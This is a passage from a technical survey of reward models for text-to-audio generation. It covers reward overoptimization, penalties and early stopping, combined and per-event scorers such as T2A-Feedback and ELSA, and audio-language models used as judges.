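The penalty determines how far the generator moves along the overoptimization curve, but it doesn't correct how the scorer ranks clips. Even at the best setting shown, the share of clips with only a dog almost quadruples.

Finding a good λ also takes a lot of computation. Jena and colleagues had to repeat training for each value, which took 32 hours of computing time on an H100 graphics processor. The best value also differed between models. One version of Stable Diffusion made good pictures at λ = 10, while a smaller version broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. In music, MusicRL's training objective included a similar penalty, but the model could still over-optimize its preference reward.

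Developers can move a trained model back towards the original without more training if the changes from training are stored as a separate set of weights added to the original ones. They multiply the added weights by a number between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues also propose relying on the original model in the early denoising steps, which determine the overall composition, and on the trained model in the later ones, which add detail. In their user study, this gave more variety, better quality and better prompt alignment than the trained model alone.

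It is unclear whether this would work for prompt adherence in sound generation. If the early steps also determine which events occur and when, using the original generator for those steps could bring back the errors that the reward was meant to fix.

*Early stopping* ends training before the outputs deteriorate. Black and colleagues looked through the pictures and chose the last version of each model saved before the decline. This needs little computation, but a person has to judge the outputs. That takes longer with sound, because a person can glance at fifty pictures on one page, while fifty ten-second clips take more than eight minutes to play. Black and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a KL penalty may work no better in practice than early stopping.

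### Combining rewards

A second reward can limit the harm from the first reward's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. *MR-FlowDPO*, for example, uses both CLAP and a production-quality predictor trained on 500 hours of audio. But adding the raw scores can leave CLAP with almost no influence, because its scores usually differ by tenths of a point or less, while production-quality scores can differ by whole points.

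Jung and colleagues therefore standardize each reward, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over a training set, before combining them:

z = (score − μ)/σ

combined reward = α · z_CLAP + (1 − α) · z_quality

Suppose one clip has a CLAP score of 0.60 and a quality score of 6.0, while another has 0.50 and 6.5. Adding the raw scores ranks the second clip higher, 7.0 to 6.6. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for CLAP and 0.7 for quality, then after standardizing, the first clip is 1.0 higher on CLAP and about 0.7 lower on quality, so it ranks higher when the two scores are weighted equally.

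Equal weights may not give the two rewards equal influence when all the clips come from one prompt. The standard deviations are calculated from clips for many prompts, and CLAP scores vary with the kind of sound as well as with the match. If CLAP scores vary much less within a prompt than across prompts, while quality varies about as much, quality will have more influence on the choice. Developers could avoid this by standardizing each reward across clips from the same prompt.

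Jung and colleagues also tested an evolutionary search, which scores partly finished clips, keeps the best and makes slightly altered copies of them. The probability of "yes" reached 92.35% and production quality 6.09 with the CLAP weight α at 0.75, compared with 90.61% and 6.47 with α at 0.25. All four figures are higher than without selection, but the higher weight still gave better adherence and lower quality. A simpler method that adds the clips' ranks on the two rewards did nearly as well (91.23% and 6.16, compared with 91.63% and 6.34 for the standardized method at equal weights). Searching increases the computation needed to generate each clip, and the paper reports no listening test.

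In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the combined reward also avoided the side effects of training on CLAP alone, but it needs reference recordings, so it cannot be used with new prompts that come without audio.

Combining rewards cannot correct a fault that none of them detects. If the prompt describes a dog and a car, a clear recording of only the dog could still score well on both CLAP and production quality.

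### Comparing a prompt with near misses

Kim, Jeong and colleagues adjust a score according to how well the same picture fits other texts. Their method, TextNorm, collects contrasting prompts x₁ to x_m, which have similar wording to the original prompt x₀ but a different meaning. For a picture y, the new reward is

exp(R(x₀, y)/τ) / [ exp(R(x₀, y)/τ) + Σ_j exp(R(x_j, y)/τ) ]

They treat this share as the scorer's confidence in the original prompt. The same formula could work with CLAP. Let the contrasting prompts be "a dog barks" and "a car drives off", with τ = 0.05 and these invented scores:

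| Clip | Dog, then car | "A dog barks" | "A car drives off" | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud dog, no car | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Dog, then car | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The clip without the car scored higher with the original prompt, but it scored even higher with "a dog barks", which shows that it fits "a dog barks" better than the original prompt. The adjustment also cancels any increase in a clip's score that is the same for every prompt in the comparison, such as an increase from drifting towards the average caption.

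If the reversed prompt is used as the contrast, the adjustment would cancel any advantage a clip has under both orders, for example because its dog is louder. The remaining difference would reflect CLAP's sensitivity to order, but it may be so small that it is mostly noise.

On the image benchmark, contrasting prompts from a language model raised the average AUC of PickScore, a preference predictor, from 0.764 to 0.780. Using unrelated prompts as the contrasts instead lowered it to 0.641. With the language model's prompts, also combining PickScore with ImageReward and subtracting a penalty when the two disagreed raised the average AUC to 0.822.

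Kim, Jeong and colleagues then trained generators on this combined, adjusted reward. When they trained on a fixed set of top-scoring pictures, people preferred the results for prompt alignment about twice as often as they preferred pictures from generators trained on the unadjusted rewards, and quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, alignment improved even more but picture quality fell. The evaluation used only 30 prompts, all from the benchmark they had used to tune the method.

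Applying this to CLAP would take little extra compute, because the clip's vector stays the same and each contrasting prompt adds only one text vector. An audio-language judge would have to answer a separate question for each prompt.

### Rewards for each step and neuron resets

Most reward training scores only the finished output, even though a diffusion model produces it over many steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that this mismatch encourages a model to overfit the final score. They train a small network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from the partly denoised picture at each step. The reward for a step is the final reward minus this prediction, so a result better than predicted reinforces the steps that led to it, as in MusicRL.

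The critic may itself overfit to the pictures it saw early in training, so Zhang and colleagues periodically reset its active neurons, the ones that respond to the input, to new starting values. Resetting the inactive neurons instead made overoptimization worse, and so did resetting all neurons, though to a lesser extent. The researchers hypothesize that inactive neurons keep the critic from fitting an imperfect reward too closely.

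They tested the method by training on one reward and evaluating with another. At similar levels of the training reward, their models scored higher on the second reward than models trained with two existing methods. Resetting active neurons also worked better than a KL penalty. The method needed fewer scored pictures to reach a given reward, but it requires training the critic and updating the generator at every denoising step.

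This evidence is limited because the second reward is also an automatic scorer. Two of the three comparisons used PickScore and HPSv2 as the training and evaluation rewards. Both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences, so they may give high scores to some of the same faults. The third comparison is a better test because it used a predictor that takes CLIP vectors for training and ImageReward, which builds on a different image-text model, for evaluation.

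### When a held-out judge fails

A *held-out judge* is a scorer not used in training. If the reward rises and the held-out judge's score falls, the generator may be exploiting the reward. If both rise, the audio may match the prompt better, or the two scorers may be making the same error.

Suppose the reward is M + E and the held-out score is M + E′, where M is the real match and E and E′ are errors of equal variance, unrelated to M. Let V be the variance of the match, W the variance of each error, and c the correlation between the errors. If all these quantities are normally distributed and selection raises the average reward by Δ, the other averages rise by

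real match: Δ · V/(V + W)

held-out score: Δ · (V + cW)/(V + W)

A reward that correlates with the real match at 0.45 gets about 20% of its variance from the match and 80% from error. When the reward rises by Δ, the real match rises by 0.2Δ. If the held-out score's errors are unrelated to the reward's, the held-out score also rises by 0.2Δ, the same as the real match. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the held-out score rises by 0.6Δ, and two-thirds of that rise is shared error.

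Scorers can share errors because they use the same encoder or similar training data, as the LAION checkpoints do. Switching from CLAP to an audio-language model does not always avoid this, since some of these models have a CLAP-type encoder. The yes-probability score could be a useful check on a generator trained with CLAP. But Li and colleagues use that score as their reward, so in their case it measures how well the generator meets its training objective.

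Scorers with different encoders can also miss the same errors. All four scorers in Kim, Jeong and colleagues' test scored the rejected picture higher for "a book and a teddy bear", although they weren't all built on the same model. In sound, the scores from two scorers that ignore event order could both rise as the car became clearer, even if the generator began putting the car before the dog more often. Detecting that change would require a judge known to recognize order, or people who listen for it.

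Held-out judges can also disagree. In Zhou and colleagues' test on face edits, their method had the highest CLIPScore, which was the reward. Among the seven methods, it also ranked first on ImageReward but sixth on HPSv2. Both are preference predictors, so a developer who checked only one could have reached a different conclusion about whether the edits had improved, depending on which one they checked.

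A fall in the held-out score can also be misread, because the score may measure something other than adherence. The drop in visual appeal for "four wolves in the park" didn't show whether the images still had the right number of wolves. MusicRL's falling MuLan score likewise had more than one possible cause.

A judge is also no longer held out if developers use it to decide when to stop training or which version to release. If they compare twenty saved versions and keep the one it scores highest, they are selecting partly for the judge's errors. They then need another judge, or new ratings from listeners, to find out how well the chosen version follows its prompts.

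## Scoring each sound event separately

A scorer can split both the prompt and the clip into individual sounds and check each one, so that one loud sound doesn't hide the absence of another. *T2A-Feedback* (May 2025) does this with two scores, one for whether the sounds are present and one for their order, and uses both to train a generator.

### From one prompt to two scores

The presence check has four steps:

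1. A language model lists the events in the prompt.
2. A separation model extracts a track from the clip for each event.
3. CLAP scores each track against the description of its event.
4. The lowest of these scores becomes the *event occurrence score*.

The separation model is AudioSep, which Liu, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Separate Anything You Describe*. It encodes the description with CLAP's text encoder, and a second network then predicts how much of each frequency to keep at each moment.

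The order check reuses the separated tracks. It rescales each track's loudness to run from 0 to 1 and takes the moment when the loudness first passes 0.3 as the event's *onset*. The language model works out which event in each pair should come first, and Kendall's tau compares that with the onsets. For n events, the usual formula is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order.

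Here are invented results for two clips of "a dog barks, then a car drives off, then a door slams":

| Event | Clip 1: CLAP score | Clip 1: onset | Clip 2: CLAP score | Clip 2: onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.48 | 0.5 s | 0.52 | 0.5 s |
| Car | 0.36 | 4.0 s | 0.45 | 3.0 s |
| Door | 0.41 | 2.5 s | 0.08 | 3.4 s |

Clip 1 has all three sounds, but the door slams before the car drives off. Its event occurrence score is 0.36, the score for the car. Two of the three pairs of sounds are in the right order, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

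Clip 2 has no door sound, and its door track contains only leftover car noise. The event occurrence score correctly drops to 0.08. But the leftover noise also has an onset, which happens to come last, so the order score is 1.

The paper's formula divides by n(n − 1), twice the usual denominator. If C and D counted each pair once, clip 1 would score 0.17 and no clip could score above 0.5. But the paper states that a matching order gives τ = 1, so C and D presumably count each pair in both directions, which gives the usual value.

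### Tests with altered captions

To test the event occurrence score, the researchers added random events to the captions of real recordings and checked how often the true caption scored higher than the altered one.

| Scorer | AudioCaps | Clotho | MusicCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP on the whole caption | 77.5% | 86.4% | 69.4% |
| PANNs, an automatic sound tagger | 82.0% | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Average of the event scores | 89.3% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
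| Lowest event score | 90.9% | 90.4% | 99.8% |

This test partly favors using the lowest event score by construction. Adding an event can't raise the minimum, so the altered caption can at best tie with the true one, as long as the language model lists the original events the same way both times. Suppose a caption has two real events and the scorer gives every event a random score. The added event would score lowest of the three a third of the time, and the other cases would be ties. If a coin flip settled the ties, this useless scorer would be right 67% of the time instead of 50%.

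An average doesn't have this advantage, because it can rise when an event is added. It still reached 89.3% on AudioCaps, which suggests that most of the improvement over CLAP comes from scoring the events separately.

Taking the minimum also makes scores hard to compare across prompts, because a prompt with more events has more chances of a low score. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the generator Make-An-Audio 2 averaged 42.05 on AudioCaps prompts but 14.21 on prompts with four or more events. Prompts with more events are harder, but part of the drop would occur even if the generator handled each event equally well. Filtering clips with a single cut-off would therefore favor prompts with fewer events, though DPO and GRPO would be unaffected.

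Even within a prompt, taking the minimum assumes that CLAP scores are comparable across sounds. If clear cars usually score 0.25 and clear dogs 0.50, then a clip with a clear car and a faint dog that scores 0.30 gets 0.25, the same as if the dog were clear. Training would put little pressure on the generator to make the dog clearer. Standardizing the scores for each kind of event might help.

The researchers tested the order score on clips with sounds placed at known times, 450 with two events and 200 with three. The scorer had to score the true description higher than one with the events reversed. The researchers also labeled the order of events in 100 generated clips by hand and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the labels.

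| Scorer | Two events | Three events | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 49.6% | 53.7% | – |
| Grounding model | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.30 |
| Order score, threshold 0.1 | 79.6% | 54.2% | 0.43 |
| Order score, threshold 0.3 | 79.1% | 57.6% | 0.52 |
| Order score, threshold 0.5 | 78.0% | 56.7% | 0.52 |

(The grounding model locates sounds without separating them, as described below.)

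With two events, the order score is far better than CLAP, which does no better than guessing. With three, the order score is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and its lead over CLAP is about one standard error (3.5 points).

With three events, the scorer was right only 57.6% of the time. Reversing the description reverses the order of all three pairs of events, so the scorer needs to judge only two pairs correctly to choose correctly. If it judged each pair as reliably as in the two-event test, with independent errors, it would be right about 89% of the time. The gap suggests that the onsets become much less reliable when a third sound is present. About 39% of AudioCaps captions mention three or more events, so this weakness affects a large share of the usual training prompts.

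### How separation and threshold errors reach the reward

The separator is weakest when the described sound isn't in the clip, which is the case a presence check has to detect. When Liu and colleagues gave AudioSep descriptions that matched nothing in the audio, it tended to suppress parts of the signal at random instead of returning silence.

In *Unleashing the Power of Natural Audio Featuring Multiple Sound Sources*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much sound separators output when asked for a sound that isn't in the mixture. AudioSep's output was on average 6.65 decibels below the original mixture, or about a fifth of the mixture's energy. Their separator, ClearSep, learned to return silence because its training included requests for absent sounds. Its output was 57 decibels below the mixture, although the results varied widely between clips.

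Leftover sound does limited harm to the presence check if it doesn't resemble the missing event. For example, barking left in the car track should still score low against "a car drives off". The risk is greater when the clip contains a similar sound, such as a low rumble, which the separator could extract as the car and which could then get a high CLAP score. A generator trained on this score might learn to add a rumble instead of a recognizable car, though no published experiment shows this.

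Faint leftover sound affects the order check more because the check rescales every track to its own loudest moment. This scales the leftover up to the same range as a real sound, so an absent event still gets an onset, as the door did in clip 2. The order score should therefore count only after a clip has passed the presence check. *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a clip as an example of wrong order only if an audio-language model has found all the events in it.

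The threshold causes errors even when separation is perfect. Suppose a car's engine starts at second 2 and grows steadily louder until second 7, and a door slams at second 3. The car's loudness passes 0.1 at 2.5 seconds, 0.3 at 3.5 and 0.5 at 4.5, so only the 0.1 threshold correctly puts the car before the door. A low threshold also picks up more leftover sound, which may be why 0.1 agreed less well with the human labels on generated clips.

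The method doesn't fit prompts that repeat a sound at separate times. If a prompt describes a dog barking both before and after a car passes, the separator gets the same description for both barks and returns one track with one onset. Neither score measures how many times the dog barks.

### Locating sounds without separating them

*Text-to-audio grounding* finds when a described sound starts and stops in the full clip, so there are no separated tracks to contaminate. In *Towards Weakly Supervised Text-to-Audio Grounding*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) compute

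s(t, n) = σ(a_t · p_n)

where a_t is the vector for one short frame of audio, p_n is the vector for a phrase, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Their model learns from ordinary captions with no timings. During training, it pools a phrase's frame scores into one score for the clip, which should be high for phrases from the clip's own caption and low for phrases about other sounds. Afterwards, the individual frame scores show where the sound is.

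Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a grounding model in *PicoAudio* to check a generator that is given exact event times and counts. Grounding can count separate occurrences of a sound, unlike the event scores in *T2A-Feedback*, although Xie and colleagues treat a burst of short sounds as one occurrence.

They also ran the check on audio they had assembled themselves, where a perfect checker would have made no errors. The model's F1 score for timing was 0.797 on clips with one kind of sound and 0.787 on clips with several. Its counts were off by an average of 0.30 occurrences per event on the first set and 0.45 on the second. These figures may be optimistic, because the clips covered only 18 kinds of sound and the same grounding model had cut the source recordings into segments.

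The order test in the table above used clips from this collection. On clips with two events, the separation method scored 79.1% and grounding scored 71.6%, even though the grounding model had helped prepare the material. *T2A-Feedback* attributes grounding's weaker performance to the limited scale of its training.

Newer work addresses that limit. *Auto-AEG* (2026) automatically builds training data for locating sounds. *SCLAP* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) trains a version of CLAP to align individual audio frames with words, using only whole-clip captions. This version locates events better than ordinary CLAP, especially short events in long recordings. Either approach could supply onsets for an order check, but it would first need testing on generated clips with three or more sounds.

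### ELSA

ELSA, the June 2026 metric by Suzuki and colleagues, also splits the prompt and separates the clip, but it keeps a score for the whole clip as well. GPT-5.2 lists the events, SAM Audio separates them, and Human-CLAP computes the similarities. For a prompt with M events,

ELSA = 0.4^M · s_whole + (1 − 0.4^M) · s_events

The whole-clip score has a weight of 0.16 with two events and 0.064 with three, so the event score dominates.

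ELSA compares every description with every track. For each description, it takes the highest similarity with any track and subtracts the average similarity over all tracks. The mean of these differences is the recall, R. Doing the same for each track across the descriptions gives the precision, P. The score s_events is 2PR/(P + R).

The next table gives invented similarities for two clips, one with a dog and a car and one with only a dog. In the second clip, the car track contains leftover barking.

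| Description | Both sounds: dog track | Both sounds: car track | Only a dog: dog track | Only a dog: car track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog barking" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "Car driving off" | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

For the clip with both sounds, P and R are both 0.183, so s_events is 0.183. For the clip without a car, P is still 0.183, but R falls to 0.018 because neither track stands out for either description, and s_events drops to 0.032. If the whole-clip scores are 0.52 and 0.56, which wrongly put the clip without a car first, ELSA still ranks the clips correctly, with scores of 0.24 and 0.12.

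When a prompt has only one event, the formula sets P and R to zero because the highest similarity equals the average. Only the whole-clip score can then distinguish clips, so ELSA should rank them exactly as Human-CLAP does. But Suzuki and colleagues report better results for ELSA than for Human-CLAP on one-event prompts, so their implementation may differ from the printed formula.

They report clear gains over similarity scores on all their rating sets, but Lin and colleagues got a different result when they reran the comparison. These are Spearman correlations with listeners' relevance ratings:

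| Rating set | ELSA, Suzuki et al. | ELSA, Lin et al. | LAION-CLAP, Suzuki et al. | LAION-CLAP, Lin et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELATE | 0.379 | 0.377 | 0.183 | 0.411 |
| PAM, sound clips | 0.465 | 0.467 | 0.221 | 0.488 |
| Clotho | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.247 | 0.378 |

The two groups report almost the same scores for ELSA, so its large lead comes from the unusually low CLAP baseline noted earlier. Against the stronger baseline, ELSA scores lower on RELATE and PAM and slightly higher on Clotho. It also scores lower on XACLE, which only Lin and colleagues tested, with 0.371 against the baseline's 0.398.

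The comparison with Human-CLAP is more informative, because ELSA uses the same embeddings. On RELATE's separate ratings for the presence of sounds, ELSA's Kendall correlation was 0.267, compared with 0.207 for Human-CLAP. This is direct evidence that scoring events separately helps detect missing sounds in generated clips. The gain was smaller for the order of sounds, where the correlation was 0.139 for ELSA and 0.101 for Human-CLAP. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that ELSA doesn't explicitly model order.

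On the Clotho ratings, replacing SAM Audio with the older AudioSep raised the Spearman correlation from 0.398 to 0.439. Keeping SAM Audio but replacing Human-CLAP lowered the correlation to 0.304 with LAION-CLAP and 0.264 with Microsoft's CLAP. The choice of CLAP model mattered more than the choice of separator, so an event-based reward still inherits many of CLAP's mistakes.

### Training on the event scores

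The training data in *T2A-Feedback* covers 41,627 prompts. Most are AudioCaps captions, and 3,769 are new captions that combine several events in a stated order. Make-An-Audio 2, AudioLDM 2 and Tango 2 each generated two clips per prompt, or 249,762 clips in total.

The researchers ranked the six clips for each prompt by event occurrence, event order and predicted acoustic quality, then combined the three rankings. Ranking discards the size of the differences between clips. In the earlier example, clip 1 ranks higher on occurrence and clip 2 on order. If the rankings count equally, the choice between them would depend on sound quality, even though clip 1 has all three sounds and clip 2 has no door. *DegDiT* (2025), which trains a generator to follow stated times, keeps the size of the differences by summing weighted scores for text match, events, timing and quality.

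The researchers then used DPO to train Make-An-Audio 2 on these rankings and, for comparison, on Audio-Alpaca, the CLAP-filtered pairs behind Tango 2. On AudioCaps prompts, the new data raised the average event occurrence score from 42.05 to 49.58, while Audio-Alpaca raised it to 44.42. This score isn't an independent check because it helped rank the training clips.

Human comparisons on T2A-EpicBench are a better test. This benchmark has 100 story-like prompts averaging 54.8 words and 4.2 events. Two annotators compared each trained model with the original generator. The table shows how often the trained model won, according to the annotators and according to the automatic scores.

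| Training data | Evaluated by | Presence | Order | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Alpaca | People | 65% | 64% | 59% |
| T2A-Feedback | People | 68% | 62% | 68% |
| Audio-Alpaca | Automatic scores | 55% | 52% | 49% |
| T2A-Feedback | Automatic scores | 58% | 64% | 52% |

People preferred both trained models to the original on every measure. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about five points, so the results for presence don't clearly show which dataset is better. The difference in quality is larger, at nine points, but quality is separate from how well the audio follows the prompt.

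T2A-Feedback led Audio-Alpaca by 12 points on the automatic score for order but trailed it by 2 points in human judgments. The 2-point difference is well within the noise, but the human judgments don't support the large automatic lead. Training may have raised the automatic score partly by exploiting its errors, which is plausible given how poorly the score did with three events. Order remained weak even on the automatic score, with the average τ rising from 0.03 to 0.13. If there were no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 51.5% to 56.5%.

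The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scoring events separately. The new dataset has more prompts than Audio-Alpaca, and its clips come from three generators instead of one. Tango 2 had a higher event occurrence score on T2A-EpicBench than the untrained Make-An-Audio 2 (19.42 to 14.21), so many of the preferred clips may have come from a better generator. Ranking the same 249,762 clips by their ordinary CLAP scores and training a second model on that ranking would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't report one.

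## Audio-language models as judges

CLAP reduces a clip to one vector before comparing it with the prompt. An audio-language model processes the two together and keeps the clip as a sequence, so it could in principle check whether each requested sound is present and whether the sounds are in the right order. How well its scores reflect this ability depends on how researchers obtain them. The open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B agrees with listeners better than any of the five LAION-CLAP checkpoints when scored with one method, but its scores are almost unrelated to listeners' ratings when another is used.

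### How the model takes in sound

These models typically join an audio encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns the clip into a sequence of vectors, each covering a short stretch of sound. The language model processes these vectors as *audio tokens* in the same sequence as the question's text tokens. At every layer, *attention* lets a token draw on the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the input. A token near the end of the question can therefore combine information from a bark early in the clip, a car late in the clip and the word "then" in the prompt. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token and builds its answer one token at a time.

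Unlike CLAP's design, this one doesn't have to average the clip over time. But the model can produce a fluent answer from the text tokens alone, without using the audio. *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* (Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in the open model Audio Flamingo 3 just before it began to answer, and found that the text tokens received more attention than the audio tokens in most layers.

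### Four ways to get a score

In a *direct rating*, the model receives the clip, the prompt and a scale, and answers with a number. On RELATE, Kuan and colleagues used the same scale as the listeners, from 0 (no match) to 10 (exact match), with descriptions for 2, 5 and 8.

In *caption-then-compare*, the model first writes a detailed caption of the clip without seeing the prompt. In a second query, a model rates how well the caption matches the prompt using only the text, so a sound missing from the caption cannot affect the rating.

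In *reasoning before a rating*, the model has both the clip and the prompt from the start, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a number. Lin and colleagues ask for step-by-step reasoning followed by a score from 1.00 to 5.00.

The *yes-probability score* needs no written answer. For a clip a and a prompt t, AQAScore asks a question q, "Does this audio contain the sound events described by the text", followed by the prompt. It then reads off two log-probabilities:

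s_yes = log p("Yes" | a, q)  and  s_no = log p("No" | a, q)

AQAScore(a, t) = exp(s_yes) / [ exp(s_yes) + exp(s_no) ]

If the log-probabilities for a clip of the dog and the car are −0.22 for "Yes" and −1.90 for "No", the probabilities are 0.803 and 0.150, with the remaining 0.048 spread over other words. The score is 0.803/(0.803 + 0.150) = 0.843. A second clip with log-probabilities of −0.25 and −1.75 would score 0.818. The model would answer "Yes" for both clips, but the scores still rank the first clip higher.

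### Agreement with listeners

The table gives Spearman correlations with listeners' relevance ratings. The first three rows come from Kuan and colleagues (January 2026) and the fourth from Lin and colleagues (November 2026).

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, RELATE | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAM | Audio Flamingo 3, RELATE | Audio Flamingo 3, PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-probability | 0.556 | 0.589 | 0.508 | 0.538 |
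| Direct rating | 0.397 | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 |
| Caption, then compare | 0.409 | 0.429 | 0.296 | 0.465 |
| Reasoning, then rating | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.193 | 0.230 |

The best LAION-CLAP checkpoint reaches 0.432 on RELATE and 0.477 on PAM. Only the yes-probability score does better, and it does so with both models. On RELATE, the Pearson correlation for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is 0.544, close to the roughly 0.56 expected from one additional listener.

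Kuan and colleagues couldn't obtain log-probabilities from commercial models, so they prompted those models for direct ratings. On RELATE, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.388 and GPT-4o-Audio scored 0.347, both below the best version of CLAP.

Direct ratings may do worse partly because the models use few of the available numbers. With a continuous score and a moderate correlation, Kendall's coefficient is about two-thirds of Spearman's, as it is for CLAP on RELATE (0.291 and 0.432). If a score takes only two values, the usual correction for ties makes the ratio √(2/3), or 0.82. The ratio for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's direct ratings is 0.81 (0.322 and 0.397), so the model probably gave most clips one of just two ratings. Used as a reward, such a score would give every clip in many groups the same rating, and GRPO learns nothing from a tied group. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities,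 would give a continuous score on the same scale, but Kuan and colleagues don't report testing this.

The choice of model affects the correlation more than the wording of the yes-or-no question does. Across nine wordings, the correlation for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on RELATE stayed between 0.516 and 0.565. A chat-tuned version of Audio Flamingo 3 reached 0.389, compared with 0.508 for the base version. Kuan and colleagues suggest that chat tuning distorts the probabilities the score relies on.

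### What could explain the drop to 0.047

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's correlation on RELATE falls from 0.397 with a direct rating to 0.047 with reasoning first. The two figures come from different papers, and reasoning was not the only change:

| | Direct rating | Reasoning, then rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scale on RELATE | 0 to 10, five points described | 1.00 to 5.00, only the ends described |
| Instructions | Rely on what is clearly audible; don't assume unclear sounds exist | Think step by step |
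| Reported result | One run, always taking the likeliest next token | Median of three random seeds |

The scale may account for some of the drop, because the correlation fell much less on PAM, from 0.395 to 0.305, where both papers used scales from 1 to 5. A finer scale doesn't guarantee finer ratings. Lin and colleagues print three examples of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's relevance reasoning, and the model gave 4.50 in all three, although listeners' averages ranged from 2.00 to 2.80.

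Long reasoning may also make a model less faithful to the audio. In *When Scaling Fails*, Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models reason through questions about audio and checked which sounds the reasoning mentioned. In the open models whose reasoning they tracked by length, longer reasoning was associated with more omitted and invented sounds and fewer correct answers. Length may not have caused the errors, because harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning.

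Length alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, since caption-then-compare also makes the model write at length, and its correlation on RELATE is 0.409. The difference may be that the model writes its caption without seeing the prompt, whereas when it reasons first, it can copy from the prompt. Kuan and colleagues also asked for brief reasoning along with a rating and saw no noticeable improvement, but they don't mention a collapse. An experiment to separate these causes would need to keep the scale and instructions fixed and change only whether the model reasons first.

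### Clips of the same prompt

The yes-probability score's lead over CLAP shrinks when both clips come from the same prompt. On RELATE pairs whose ratings differ by more than two points, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best CLAP checkpoint. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/420, so the test apparently has 420 pairs and the judge leads by seven pairs. The judge's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 78.1% depending on how the question was worded, a wider gap than its lead over CLAP.

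This seems at odds with the large gap in correlation (0.556 versus 0.432). Part of the judge's advantage may come from comparing clips from different prompts. The judge may also be better at ranking closely matched clips, which the pair test leaves out.

On BATON's pairs, which all come from one generator, the judge's lead over CLAP is clearer for longer prompts. With two sounds, the judge was right 71.0% of the time and the best CLAP checkpoint 69.0%. With three sounds, where annotators judged order, the judge was right 67.8% of the time and CLAP 61.9%. If all three-sound pairs had equal influence in training, each wrong label would cancel a right one, so the judge's labels would have 36% of the effect of perfect labels and CLAP's would have 24%.

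The gains are largest on CompA, which tests order and attributes with matched clips and captions. All figures are percentages, and the LAION row shows the best result from five checkpoints in each column.

| Scorer | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attribute: text | Attribute: audio | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, yes-probability | 67.0 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 24.9 |
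| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, yes-probability | 50.0 | 35.0 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, yes-probability | 51.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 33.7 | 18.9 |
| CompA-CLAP | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Best LAION-CLAP | 21.5 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 37.1 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| Humans | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got every comparison right in 52.0% of items on the audio side of the order test, the side that matters most for a reward, even though the question only asks whether the clip contains the described events. If it got one of the two comparisons right in each failed item, it would choose the right clip about 76% of the time (ignoring the items with three clips). Using it as a reward could therefore teach order to some extent, which LAION-CLAP can hardly do. On attributes, such as whether the baby or the man is crying, its lead over CLAP is smaller and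 it remains far below human performance.

### Cottage: a judge that explains its ratings

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write an explanation and then a rating, for either relevance or sound quality, and called the result Cottage. The explanation can show a developer what is wrong with a clip, which a yes-probability doesn't.

The training data came from 10,362 clips in the training sets of RELATE and XACLE. The clips already had relevance ratings, and five new quality ratings were collected for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example explanations. It received each clip and its average human rating, along with the prompt if the rating was for relevance, and had to write reasoning that led to that rating without revealing that it had been given the number. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B then learned to reproduce the reasoning and the rating.

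This keeps the explanations consistent with the listeners' ratings, but they can still be false. If listeners gave a clip 2 out of 5 and Gemini detected no fault, it was still instructed to argue for a low rating. Cottage could learn from such cases to name plausible faults that may not be real.

The second stage of training uses reinforcement learning. For every clip, the model writes eight explanations with ratings. The chance that clip i is better than clip j, according to the k-th rating of clip i, is

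p_k(i, j) = Φ( (s_k(i) − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j² + ε) )

Here s_k(i) is that rating, μ_j is the average of clip j's eight ratings, and σ_i² and σ_j² are the variances of the two sets. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The target p* is 1 if listeners rated clip i higher, 0 if they rated it lower, and 0.5 for a tie. The reward for the comparison is

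√(p* · p_k) + √( (1 − p*)(1 − p_k) )

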